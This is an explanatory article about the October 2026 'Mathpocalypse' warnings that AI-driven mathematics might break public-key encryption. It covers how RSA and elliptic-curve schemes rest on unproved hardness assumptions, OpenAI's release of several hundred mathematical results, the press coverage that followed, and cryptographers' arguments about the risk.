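# The "Mathpocalypse" warnings of October 2026 about AI and public-key encryption

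## How public-key encryption depends on unproved mathematics

The "Mathpocalypse" warnings were public statements, beginning in October 2026, that artificial intelligence might find flaws in the mathematics behind public-key cryptography. They followed OpenAI's release, on October 6, of hundreds of mathematical results that an unreleased model had found. Public-key cryptography uses two linked keys, one published and one secret, to encrypt and sign data, so that strangers can communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Banks, email providers, messaging apps and digital currencies depend on it. Nobody has proved that it is secure, so news about open problems in pure mathematics could worry people who care mostly about payments.

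Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) explained that the key had to be sent ahead by courier or registered mail, and that businesses could hardly postpone a first conversation until it arrived. Large networks also needed too many keys. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately, so a thousand users would need almost half a million keys. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each user two keys, an enciphering key published in a directory and a deciphering key kept private. The scheme would work only if computing the private key from the published one was infeasible, meaning that it was possible in principle but would take far too much computation.

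They had no practical system of this kind, but they did have a method for two people to agree on a shared key over an open line. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised a practical system in 1977 and published it in a journal the next year, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. It is now called RSA, after their initials.

### Encrypting and signing

The two keys can be used in either order. If Bob wants to send Alice a private message, he encrypts it with her public key, and only her secret key can decrypt it. If Alice wants to prove that she approved a message, she applies her secret key to it and sends the result. The result is a digital signature, a number computed with a secret key that lets anyone with the public key check who approved a message or payment. A signature does not keep the message secret. It has to depend on the message as well as the signer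 because otherwise, as Rivest and colleagues pointed out, a recipient could move it from one message to another.

If encryption fails, outsiders can read messages, including ones they recorded years ago. A failure of signatures would let them issue orders in someone else's name.

When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, the site sends its public key. The browser uses that key to check messages the site has signed and to agree on a shared secret key that encrypts everything afterwards. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary, describes a similar step at the start of a conversation on Signal, the messaging app. Because the two phones work out the key between themselves, the users don't have to trust the company relaying their messages.

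Online banking runs over HTTPS, so it relies on both encryption and signatures. Rivest and colleagues had already imagined a home device that would sign electronic checks, each with a unique number so that the bank would honor it only once. Bitcoin needs only signatures, since its ledger of payments is public and there is little to conceal. It uses elliptic-curve cryptography to authorize transactions, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). Anyone who could forge an owner's signature could spend that owner's coins.

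### RSA with small numbers

Teachers often introduce RSA with the primes 61 and 53. Woitzik's lecture slides (2013) and a computer worksheet from Cornell College both work through this example.

The key's owner multiplies the primes to get 3,233, then subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 60 × 52, to get 3,120. The public exponent can be any number between 1 and 3,120 that shares no factor with 3,120; here it is 17. The secret exponent times 17 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3,120. The number 2,753 works because 17 × 2,753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3,120 + 1.

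The owner publishes 3,233 and 17, and keeps 2,753 and the two primes secret. Suppose the message is the number 65. The sender raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and keeps only the remainder, which is 2,790. The recipient raises 2,790 to the power 2,753, divides by 3,233 again, and the remainder is 65. In the usual notation, where "mod" means "the remainder after dividing by":

65^17 mod 3,233 = 2,790

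2,790^2,753 mod 3,233 = 65

Decryption recovers the message because of a theorem of Fermat and Euler. If a number shares no factor with 3,233, raising it to the power 3,120 and dividing by 3,233 leaves a remainder of 1. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 46,801, which is one more than a multiple of 3,120, so the message comes back unchanged. Rivest and colleagues proved that this also works for the few messages that share a factor with 3,233.

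Signing runs the same machinery in reverse. The owner raises 65 to the secret power 2,753 and gets 588. Anyone can raise 588 to the public power 17, find 65, and conclude that the holder of the secret exponent produced it. (Real software adds safeguards, such as random padding before encryption, that the toy version leaves out.)

The trouble with the toy version is that 3,233 is public, and a patient schoolchild can find its two prime factors. With 61 and 53 in hand, anyone can repeat the owner's arithmetic and arrive at 2,753. So the primes have to be large enough that nobody can recover them from their product. Rivest and colleagues recommended a product of about 200 digits and printed estimates of how long factoring would take with the fastest method they knew, on a machine performing a million operations a second:

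| Digits in the public number | Estimated time to factor |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 hours |
| 100 | 74 years |
| 200 | 3.8 billion years |
| 300 | 4.9 million billion years |

The 200-digit recommendation did not last, because computers became faster and factoring methods improved. In February 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, and on September 3, 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Neither result endangers the keys in use now. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that real keys have about 2,000 binary digits or more, over twice the length of RSA-260. A common key size, 2,048 bits, is 617 decimal digits.

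Longer keys protect well against steady progress in attacks. They would be much less useful against a method that needed hardly any more computation to break a longer key, because lengthening the key would then increase the owner's work about as fast as the attacker's.

### The assumption underneath

Public-key encryption depends on what cryptographers call a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that no practical method exists for solving a certain mathematical problem. For RSA the problem is factoring, or something close to it. Rivest and colleagues wrote that "no techniques exist to prove that an encryption scheme is secure", and they invited readers to try to break theirs.

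RSA has not been proved secure. Nobody has shown that factoring large numbers is hard, or that factoring is the only way to break RSA. Its inventors suspected that any general method of breaking RSA would also yield a fast way to factor, but they could not prove it.

Elliptic-curve systems rest on a different but related problem to the one in the 1976 paper. Diffie and Hellman had each user raise a fixed number to a secret power and publish the remainder after division by a large prime. Computing the remainder is quick, but recovering the secret power from it seemed to them very slow. For a prime of about 200 bits, they counted at most 400 multiplications to compute the remainder and roughly 10^30 operations to recover the power. They added that if someone found a fast enough way to recover it, the system "would be broken". ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, which Bitcoin,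 Ethereum and many websites use, replaces the powers with steps along a curve. The secret key is the number of steps, and the public key is the point where they end. The scheme depends on nobody having a practical way to work out the number of steps from the end point.

No one has proved that public-key encryption is hard to break, partly because a proof would also have to settle a much bigger question. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only modestly (as a polynomial) with the length of the input. NP is, loosely, the set of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Breaking a public-key system always falls within NP, since a guessed key is easy to test. A proof that no fast break exists would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which was a famous open question in 1976 and still is. Proving that P and NP differ would not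 be enough to show that encryption is secure, because, as Diffie and Hellman explained, the theory mostly concerns the worst case, while a cipher has to be hard to break in the typical case.

Without a proof, confidence in public-key encryption rests on a long record of failure. Rivest and colleagues noted that famous mathematicians had worked on factoring for three hundred years. They also cited the US government's encryption standard of the day, which IBM had "certified" by spending seventeen man-years trying, and failing, to break it. Engineers in other fields routinely rely on similar evidence. It is real evidence, but it reflects the abilities of the people who searched and the tools they had. The old failures would count for less if a much stronger searcher came along, and the October 2026 warnings were about that possibility.

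By early December there was some doubt about whether public-key encryption was still unbroken. In *Prince*, Constantin (2026) reported that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took new guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote on December 5 that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the official warnings, but that to the best of his understanding nobody had "cracked" encryption. No one has published a practical break of RSA or ECDSA at the key sizes in use.

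### Quantum computers, new mathematics and software bugs

A headline about broken encryption can refer to any of three quite different dangers, which call for different responses.

A quantum computer exploits quantum physics to perform certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large one could factor big numbers efficiently, and his approach also defeats elliptic-curve systems. Security specialists use "Q-day" to mean the future day when a quantum computer could break today's common public-key systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that no machine that large exists yet, despite billions of dollars of investment. Q-day already matters, though, because someone can store encrypted traffic now and read it then.

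The response to this danger is post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key systems that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. These systems also rely on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, but the problems are different. The move to the new standards had begun before the October warnings.

New mathematics is a separate danger, and AI has drawn attention to it. A person or an AI model could find a better way to break encryption that runs on existing computers. There may be little warning, whereas outsiders can at least partly follow progress on a quantum computer because it is a large engineering project. AI Frontiers recounts the case of SIKE, a supposedly quantum-resistant candidate scheme that had passed early rounds of evaluation at NIST, the US standards institute, before researchers showed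 in 2022 that an ordinary PC could break it in about an hour. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was referring to the danger from new mathematics when he told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that secures the internet.

A software bug is a mistake in the program that carries out the mathematics, such as choosing secret numbers that are not random enough. It does not affect the mathematics itself. According to the slides for BYU's course *CS 465 Computer Security*, RSA has withstood years of study, but attacks on particular implementations of it have succeeded. The usual remedy is to patch the faulty program, and the keys of people who did not use it remain good.

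AI also affects this third danger, so it is easy to confuse with the second. Schneier wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* in June 2026 that AI had shown a superhuman ability to find software vulnerabilities but "isn't advancing cryptography". His claim about vulnerabilities has held up better than his claim about cryptography.

### Why symmetric encryption is a separate matter

Symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one secret key, protects most of the data that crosses the internet. The most common example is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Public-key methods are slower, so software typically uses them at the start of a connection to agree on a key and then switches to AES. Rivest and colleagues suggested this combination in their original paper. An eavesdropper who worked out the shared key from the public-key exchange could therefore read the conversation even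 if AES itself were perfectly sound.

Public-key and symmetric encryption also rely on different kinds of mathematics. A public-key system needs an operation that anyone can perform but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Few known problems have the structure to allow this, and that same structure might give attackers a shortcut. A symmetric cipher only has to scramble data thoroughly, which can be done in many ways. Schneier, quoted by AI Frontiers, calls symmetric encryption "so much nonlinear muddle". It is also easy to strengthen, because each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. RSA gains much less from an extra bit. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric one.

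No one has proved AES secure either, so it differs from public-key encryption in how much cryptographers trust it. In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo illustrated the difference by describing several worlds we might live in. Public-key encryption is possible in the one he called "Cryptomania" but not in "Minicrypt", where symmetric encryption is still possible because some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

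Digital signatures would survive in Minicrypt too, because they do not need the close link to encryption that they have in RSA. Diffie and Hellman described a scheme, which they credited to Leslie Lamport, that builds signatures from any function that is hard to reverse, though the signatures are very long. ECDSA instead depends on the structured mathematics of elliptic curves, so the possibility of secure signatures would not protect a Bitcoin owner until Bitcoin had switched to them.

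## What OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 and how the warnings spread

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical papers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credited them to an internal model that the company had not yet released. The announcement gave no total, and press totals differ because reporters counted different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about 372 problems. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* gives "more than 300", and The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, gives "more than 350". Both are looser counts of the problems. Some outlets gave 719 papers, which leaves out three that OpenAI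 withdrew within a day.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, in which a single case refutes a general claim.

The result that most startled mathematicians concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge of the strip. In a 199-page paper, the model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which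 implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method exists.

### The model

OpenAI has disclosed little about the model. It began training on August 28, according to OpenAI's September 21 notice, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By then, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and more than a hundred other long-standing questions. The October release came 39 days after training began. OpenAI had been publishing results from unreleased models since May, when it announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. It then published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The jump from ten results to 372 was what surprised people.

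The cost had fallen too. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used ten thousand AI agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI said each result took ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, an average of about three hours of thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result.

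Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Joseph Howlett of Scientific American that the single-prompt account should count as unverified until OpenAI named the model and other people could reproduce the results. In Howlett's report, which circulated in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Новый прорыв ИИ. OpenAI объявила о решении сотен математических задач* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson admitted that some results had taken several attempts. The Riemann result was another exception, since OpenAI's own notes separate it from the standard procedure.

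An independent group of mathematicians had advised AI companies to disclose the model, the exact prompt and the computing time for every result. OpenAI gave an average computing time and, by Leech and colleagues' count, prompts for ten proofs. It did report that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven, well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

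That success rate matters for encryption as much as the famous theorems do. A model that fails ten times out of eleven can't be counted on to find a particular flaw, but if attempts really are this cheap, whoever controls the model can make a great many of them. OpenAI also announced that it was working toward releasing the model, which would let others run the same searches.

### What a computer had checked

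OpenAI published many of the papers with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, the company had put the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 papers (about 42 percent) into Lean. The Riemann result and the Unique Games proof both have Lean certificates.

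A certificate removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the statement typed into Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this for the collection. A mismatch is unlikely in the Riemann case, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library.

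The other 58 percent were less certain. OpenAI warned in the notes to the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and errors soon turned up. It withdrew three papers that shared a sign error and repaired 14 others within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Some results also depend on others. For example, the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release. The original problem asks whether any procedure can tell if an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians settled it in 1970, but the version for fractions had remained open.

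A proof can be checked without being understood, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* on October 7 that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the model's paper too badly written for anyone to read without an AI's help. The proof uses a kind of code that she had never seen, and she called it "some alien craziness". The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a passage in which Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who had looked up the solution to one of his favorite problems. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the company's own mathematicians did not yet understand many of the results.

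### No method of breaking encryption

The release contained no method for breaking encryption. On October 9 Aaronson added a note to his post answering common questions, and wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results.

Several of the results concern basic computations, which may have encouraged the idea that they were a threat. The model found slightly faster ways to multiply whole numbers and to compute the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analyzing signals. The best earlier methods took roughly n log n steps for an input of size n, and for the Fourier transform no one had improved on that since the 1960s. The new methods only replace log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999 (Aaronson was unsure how many nines there were), a saving too small to affect the security of anyone's bank account.

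*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. None of the paper titles mentions factoring large whole numbers, the problem behind RSA, or recovering a secret key from an elliptic curve. One mentions factoring polynomials, which computers could already do quickly using random choices.

Both points are about what the theorems state, but a proof can also contain a technique that someone later uses for another purpose, and people could hardly judge that while the proofs were unread. Aaronson himself expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 cases would find practical uses for some of them. The papers also did not show everything the companies' models could do. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent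 months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

### From "Mathocalypse" to "Mathpocalypse"

The word "Mathocalypse" began as a joke about mathematicians rather than encryption. Aaronson's post of October 7 contains its earliest known dated use, though it is unclear whether he coined the word. The post opens with his nine-year-old son taunting Moshkovitz because a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

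Other writers used the word, or variants of it, in much the same sense. On October 9, Barker (2026) asked in *Mathspocalypse now* whether AI had made maths pointless. By October 10, The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, had asked "Is this the 'mathocalypse'?" in a headline. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reprinted that article as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

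The spelling "Mathpocalypse" reached a wide audience on October 12 through a Fortune article, *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026). Jeff John Roberts credited the word to unnamed "others" but used it for something new, the possibility that AI would find flaws in encryption. The change was easy to miss because hundreds of mathematicians were in shock that week, and someone who had seen the word in both settings could reasonably have assumed that encryption had shocked the mathematicians.

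The phrase "judgment day for mathematics" had a similar history. Roberts attributes it to The Economist without giving a title, date or link, and puts it in the opening lines of an article about banking passwords and Bitcoin. The phrase is about mathematics, so it is not evidence that The Economist thought encryption was in danger.

### The Fortune article

Roberts is Fortune's finance and crypto editor, and his article is closer to a column than to a news report. He writes in the first person, jokes about an "AI dark lord", and admits that he has no idea whether one of the proposals he describes would work. Nothing in the article indicates that he interviewed anyone. Most of what he reports comes from public posts, and some of it has no stated source:

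| What Roberts reports | Whom he credits | What he links to |
|---|---|---|
| "We might lose public key cryptography" | "a prominent cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins" | Nothing |
| Crypto holders should plan for "bunker mode" | "one Bitcoin researcher" | A post on X by Justin Drake |
| That advice is too drastic for now | "Other crypto experts" | Nothing |
| A thief with a working attack would steal slowly, to avoid notice | TBPN, a technology talk show | A YouTube video |
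| There is a 95 percent chance that everything is fine | Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly | Qureshi's essay on X |

Roberts does not name the source of the article's most alarming sentence, so readers cannot look up what else that person said. The man he calls a Bitcoin researcher is better known for his work on Ethereum. Although the headline mentions "cyber and finance experts", the article quotes one cybersecurity expert and no bankers. Its finance people work in the cryptocurrency business, and Roberts himself calls them "paranoid at the best of times". Qureshi, the only expert he names, thinks encryption is very probably safe.

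Roberts tells readers that the papers do not describe a new way to hack computers, and that encryption algorithms may hold up for years. But he argues that because the model solved problems that had defeated leading mathematicians for decades, it or a similar one may be able to find flaws that cryptographers have missed. That worry is reasonable, and people with far more expertise were voicing it too.

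He then claims that if the algorithms do have flaws, someone will eventually find them with AI. The release does not support this. The model failed on most of the problems OpenAI gave it, and a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography could be harder to find than any of the solutions it found. A better model might find such a flaw, but that is a forecast about future models.

Roberts's reading of the markets is weaker still. He is encouraged that the news "created barely a ripple", and takes this as a sign that financial leaders have some time. But he has just repeated TBPN's point that a competent thief would avoid disturbing prices. If so, prices would look much the same whether or not someone had an attack. Calm trading shows that investors were not worried, but they had no special knowledge of the mathematics.

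Roberts also writes that, "contrary to some reports", the release will not bring Q-day forward. He does not identify the reports or explain his reasoning, but he is right, because the papers do not help anyone build a large quantum computer. Some of them prove theorems about what quantum computers could do in principle, which may be where the confusion started. Aaronson lists several, including one that answers a question he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 about whether an ordinary yes-or-no lookup device could help a quantum computer carry out any operation at all. The paper shows that it could, but does not provide an efficient way to construct the device.

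The correction should not have reassured anyone much. Roberts was worried about a possible attack that would run on existing computers, so it could come before Q-day.

### Who did the reporting

In the first few days the press mostly covered the effect on mathematics, and a handful of newsrooms did most of the original reporting. Howlett interviewed OpenAI's spokesperson, Sutherland and the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt for Scientific American. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) summarizes his article, and the Russian version is a translation of it. The New York Times published its report on October 8, and The Straits Times reprinted it two days later. The Verge gathered reactions from more than three dozen mathematicians, which Signal Desk condensed. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quoted the mathematicians advising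 OpenAI, who described the publication as "the beginning, not the completion".

Encryption reached the headlines the following week. Fortune published Roberts's article just before 7 a.m. Eastern time on October 12. About eight hours later TechRadar ran Cawley (2026), *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, which used Fortune's spelling and mentioned "experts" in its headline. The timing and spelling suggest that Christian Cawley was following Fortune, although he could have picked up the word elsewhere.

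At about the same time, The Information's coverage moved from mathematicians to cryptographers. In the week of the release, Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* compared mathematicians' anxiety with what software engineers had been feeling for months. The site's mid-October newsletter described concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers. The Information filed it under Diffie, Hellman and Johns Hopkins University, which suggests that it did its own reporting rather than rewriting Fortune's. The filing may also mean that The Information and Roberts drew on the same Johns Hopkins expert, in which case their warnings were not fully independent.

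The story then spread abroad. The German science magazine Spektrum covered it in mid-October. On October 28 the Russian technology site 3DNews relayed a Financial Times report, which brought the warnings to more readers but added no new source.

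## The cryptographers and mathematicians who said encryption might fail

The starkest warning in Fortune's article was Roberts's quote from a Johns Hopkins expert: "We might lose public key cryptography." The article does not name the expert. Matthew Green, a cryptographer there who writes a well-known blog about encryption, is a reasonable guess, but Johns Hopkins has other cryptographers, so it would be unfair to attribute the quote to him.

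The warning would be hard to assess even if the expert were named. "Might" can mean anything from a one in a thousand chance to an even chance, and the words Roberts quotes include no date by which the loss might happen. He presents the remark as a response to OpenAI's release but doesn't say when the expert made it.

It is also unclear what "we" might lose. The expert may have meant the systems in use today, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves. Governments and companies already plan to replace those, so losing them early would mean a rushed and expensive upgrade. Or the expert may have meant all public-key cryptography, including the replacements. In that case strangers could no longer agree on a secret over the internet without trusting a third party. Fortune's article doesn't make clear which the expert meant.

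### What Matthew Green wrote in July

Green had written about AI and codebreaking under his own name ten weeks before the release. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), his blog post of July 29, discussed two attacks that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found: one on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating, and one on a simplified version of AES.

Green took the HAWK attack seriously. He wrote that the scheme had had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely would not. He thought much less of the other result, calling it "a small increment in our knowledge", and he saw no wildly new mathematics in either. It amused him that Anthropic had produced the results without a large group of specialists carefully steering the model. As far as he could tell, the team had told it to get results and kept it working until it did.

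That detail is more worrying than the attacks themselves. If a model only needs someone to keep telling it to try again, the computing budget, rather than the world's supply of experts, limits how many attacks it can look for.

Even so, Green was more hopeful than alarmed in July. The internet is moving from RSA and elliptic curves to post-quantum systems, which rely on mathematical problems that are newer to cryptographers. He argued that this was about the best time to get a powerful new tool for finding weaknesses, since in the best case everyone would have better reasons to trust the problems that survived. HAWK supports his point, because it was broken while it was still a candidate, before banks or browsers depended on it.

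Green did say that the good news would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems together, or if the real world turned out to be Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's imagined world in which public-key encryption is impossible. The sentence in Fortune, read in the broader of its two senses, describes that same exception. So if Green did say it, he may have changed his mind only about how likely the exception was.

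### Diffie, Hellman and the unnamed experts

The most eminent names connected with the October warnings are Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who shared the 2015 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on public-key cryptography. The Information filed its newsletter about the release under both men's names, but the newsletter's public summary does not identify either man as one of the worried cryptographers it describes.

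A subject label on an article is poor evidence of anyone's opinion. The article may include an interview with the two men, or it may just mention them as founders of the field. In their 1976 paper, they acknowledged that a fast enough method would break their system, but that was a point about mathematics and does not show what either man thinks of AI fifty years later.

The European coverage also needs careful reading. Spektrum ran a headline about mathematicians worried that AI would crack "our" encryption, but the summary below it said only that the mathematical abilities of language models *could* endanger it. Neither line names a mathematician. The 3DNews account of the Financial Times report is a secondhand summary in another language, so it is no basis for attributing particular words to an expert.

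This leaves few named people who both said that encryption might fail and explained why. The longest explanation came before the release.

### Govind Pimpale's case

Govind Pimpale published his essay as a guest commentary for AI Frontiers on September 9, nearly four weeks before OpenAI posted its papers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, also published it. Pimpale draws on other people's published work and reports no codebreaking of his own.

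He was reacting to earlier results, including the Navier–Stokes solution and a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions by Anthropic's Claude Fable. He granted that such results change very little in daily life, because most famous open problems have few practical uses. The security of public-key encryption is an exception. He used "public-key encryption" to mean only the step in which two strangers agree on a secret key, not digital signatures.

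Pimpale's central claim is bolder than the one in Fortune. He wrote that AI "appears to have a real shot" at proving that every system of the relevant kind is breakable, which he acknowledged is much harder than breaking one particular system. He gave no probability or date. Elsewhere in the essay, he said only that "we shouldn't discount this possibility".

Public-key systems need structured mathematics, and Pimpale suggests that any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be clean enough to let an eavesdropper work it out. He points to systems that have already failed, including SIKE and McEliece. McEliece, which is built on error-correcting codes, had survived attacks for nearly fifty years. In August 2026 researchers published an attack on it, acknowledging help from AI. Their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below the security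 thresholds that NIST had set.

These failures are suggestive, but they are not enough to support a claim about every possible system. A system that falls below a threshold may still be far from broken in practice, and NIST holds its evaluations so that weak candidates fail early. A general proof would have to connect problems that look unrelated, such as factoring, codes and grids of points. Pimpale does not describe how such a proof might work.

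Pimpale also argues that AI would be good at the search because attacks on a cipher are easy to check. An attack either recovers the key or does not. AI companies already train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when success is clear. Researchers can also weaken a cipher until a model can break it, then make the next one slightly harder. Pimpale expects the training that made models good at programming and mathematics to extend naturally to codebreaking.

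This is plausible for complete breaks but less convincing for the partial progress that usually comes first. If someone found a way to cut the computing time for an attack from a trillion years to a billion, nobody could run the attack to see whether it works, so a person or a proof checker would have to confirm the analysis.

Another reason for concern is how much labor AI could add to a small field. The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where most cryptographers share new research, received about 2,300 submissions in 2025. Pimpale infers that there are only a few thousand active researchers in the world, and perhaps a few hundred for any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. He wrote that AI models may not be as clever as the best of them, a concession that looks dated after October, but that they will do the "schlep work" of following every lead to its end.

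Pimpale also makes a more modest argument, which is the strongest in the essay because it does not need a grand theorem. He cites a NIST estimate that the world takes 10 to 20 years to adopt a new encryption method. If AI kept finding flaws in one system after another, each specific to that system, the replacements might be broken before they were fully installed. People would then have no encryption they could rely on, even if secure systems could exist in principle.

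### Life without public-key encryption

Unlike most of the others who gave warnings, Pimpale describes what would happen after public-key encryption failed. Much would survive, including symmetric encryption, signed software updates and, he thinks, even cryptocurrencies.

Private conversation between strangers would suffer most. Two Signal users would have to meet first, perhaps so one could scan a code on the other's phone. People can't exchange keys in person with every website they visit, so web browsing would need a trusted go-between. When someone wanted to visit a site, this service would send the same new key to the visitor and the site. Each user would first need a secure connection to the service. To set this up, Pimpale suggests sending people a physical object containing a key, much as mobile carriers do with SIM cards. Browsers could hide most of this and still show the familiar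 lock icon.

The arrangement is technically ordinary. Kerberos, which many companies use for logins on their internal networks, already works in roughly this way. The trouble is political, because the go-between could read everything and forge messages from anyone, and a government could order it to do so. Pimpale compares this with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government proposed in the 1990s and to which it would have held a key. The chip failed partly because people could use public-key encryption instead, which they could not do in Pimpale's scenario.

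He proposes building the replacement now, though he hopes it will never be needed. He would split the go-between's role among several organizations in different countries, so that producing a key would require, for example, at least three of five to cooperate. A court order in one country would then not be enough to obtain a key. He admits this is weaker than today's encryption, which does not require users to trust any provider.

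Pimpale likens the situation to 1994, when Shor's method appeared and cryptographers began preparing for quantum computers that did not exist. The comparison supports starting early, but Shor had published a specific method, so designers knew which problems to avoid. Nobody can say in advance which problems an AI mathematician could solve easily. This may be why Pimpale proposes doing without public-key encryption altogether, rather than looking for a better kind as cryptographers did in the 1990s.

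### The argument, step by step

Most versions of the warning rely on some or all of the same reasoning:

1. Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key encryption are hard to solve.
2. People trust them because researchers have tried to solve them and failed, but not many researchers have tried.
3. AI now solves problems that resisted researchers of the same caliber for decades.
4. So the researchers' failure is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

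No one in the dispute denies that the hardness assumptions are unproved. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, a December 1 post on the forum LessWrong, benwr (2026) wrote that, in principle, someone could find a fast method tomorrow. Pimpale also wrote that there was no fundamental reason why it could not happen "tomorrow". This was just as true in 1977, so it can't by itself explain why anyone should worry more in 2026 than in 2025.

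benwr and Pimpale differ over how much encryption is in doubt. benwr's point applies to any problem that is easy to pose and hard to solve, which would include symmetric encryption, though benwr allows that there are sometimes informal reasons to expect a problem to stay hard. Pimpale limits his warning to public-key encryption and reports a broad consensus among specialists that secure symmetric encryption is probably possible.

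The claim that few people have tested the assumptions is mainly Pimpale's, and it is weaker than it looks. His figure of a few hundred people is reasonable for the branches of post-quantum cryptography it describes, but it doesn't cover factoring, which mathematicians had studied for centuries before RSA existed. An archive of public papers also leaves out everyone who works in secret. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and Pimpale himself says that intelligence agencies tend to keep broken algorithms to themselves. Outsiders can't count the agencies' failed attempts to break encryption, which would be further evidence that it is sound, or their successes, which would mean that it is already less safe than people think.

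October's release bears on the claim about AI's abilities. Leech and colleagues report that the model's apparent proofs covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, and included at least three results of the standard that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the field. When Pimpale wrote in September, he could cite about a dozen such results. The evidence is mixed on whether this skill carries over to breaking encryption. Aaronson saw no direct practical use for the October results but was impatient with people who dwelt on that. He thought they misunderstood how mathematics eventually leads to advances in the rest of science and technology.

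Some invented numbers show how the conclusion follows. Suppose that before anyone had looked, there was a 50 percent chance that a fast way to break some system existed. Suppose also that if it existed, human researchers would have had a 90 percent chance of finding it by now. They have not found it, so the chance that it exists falls to about 9 percent:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

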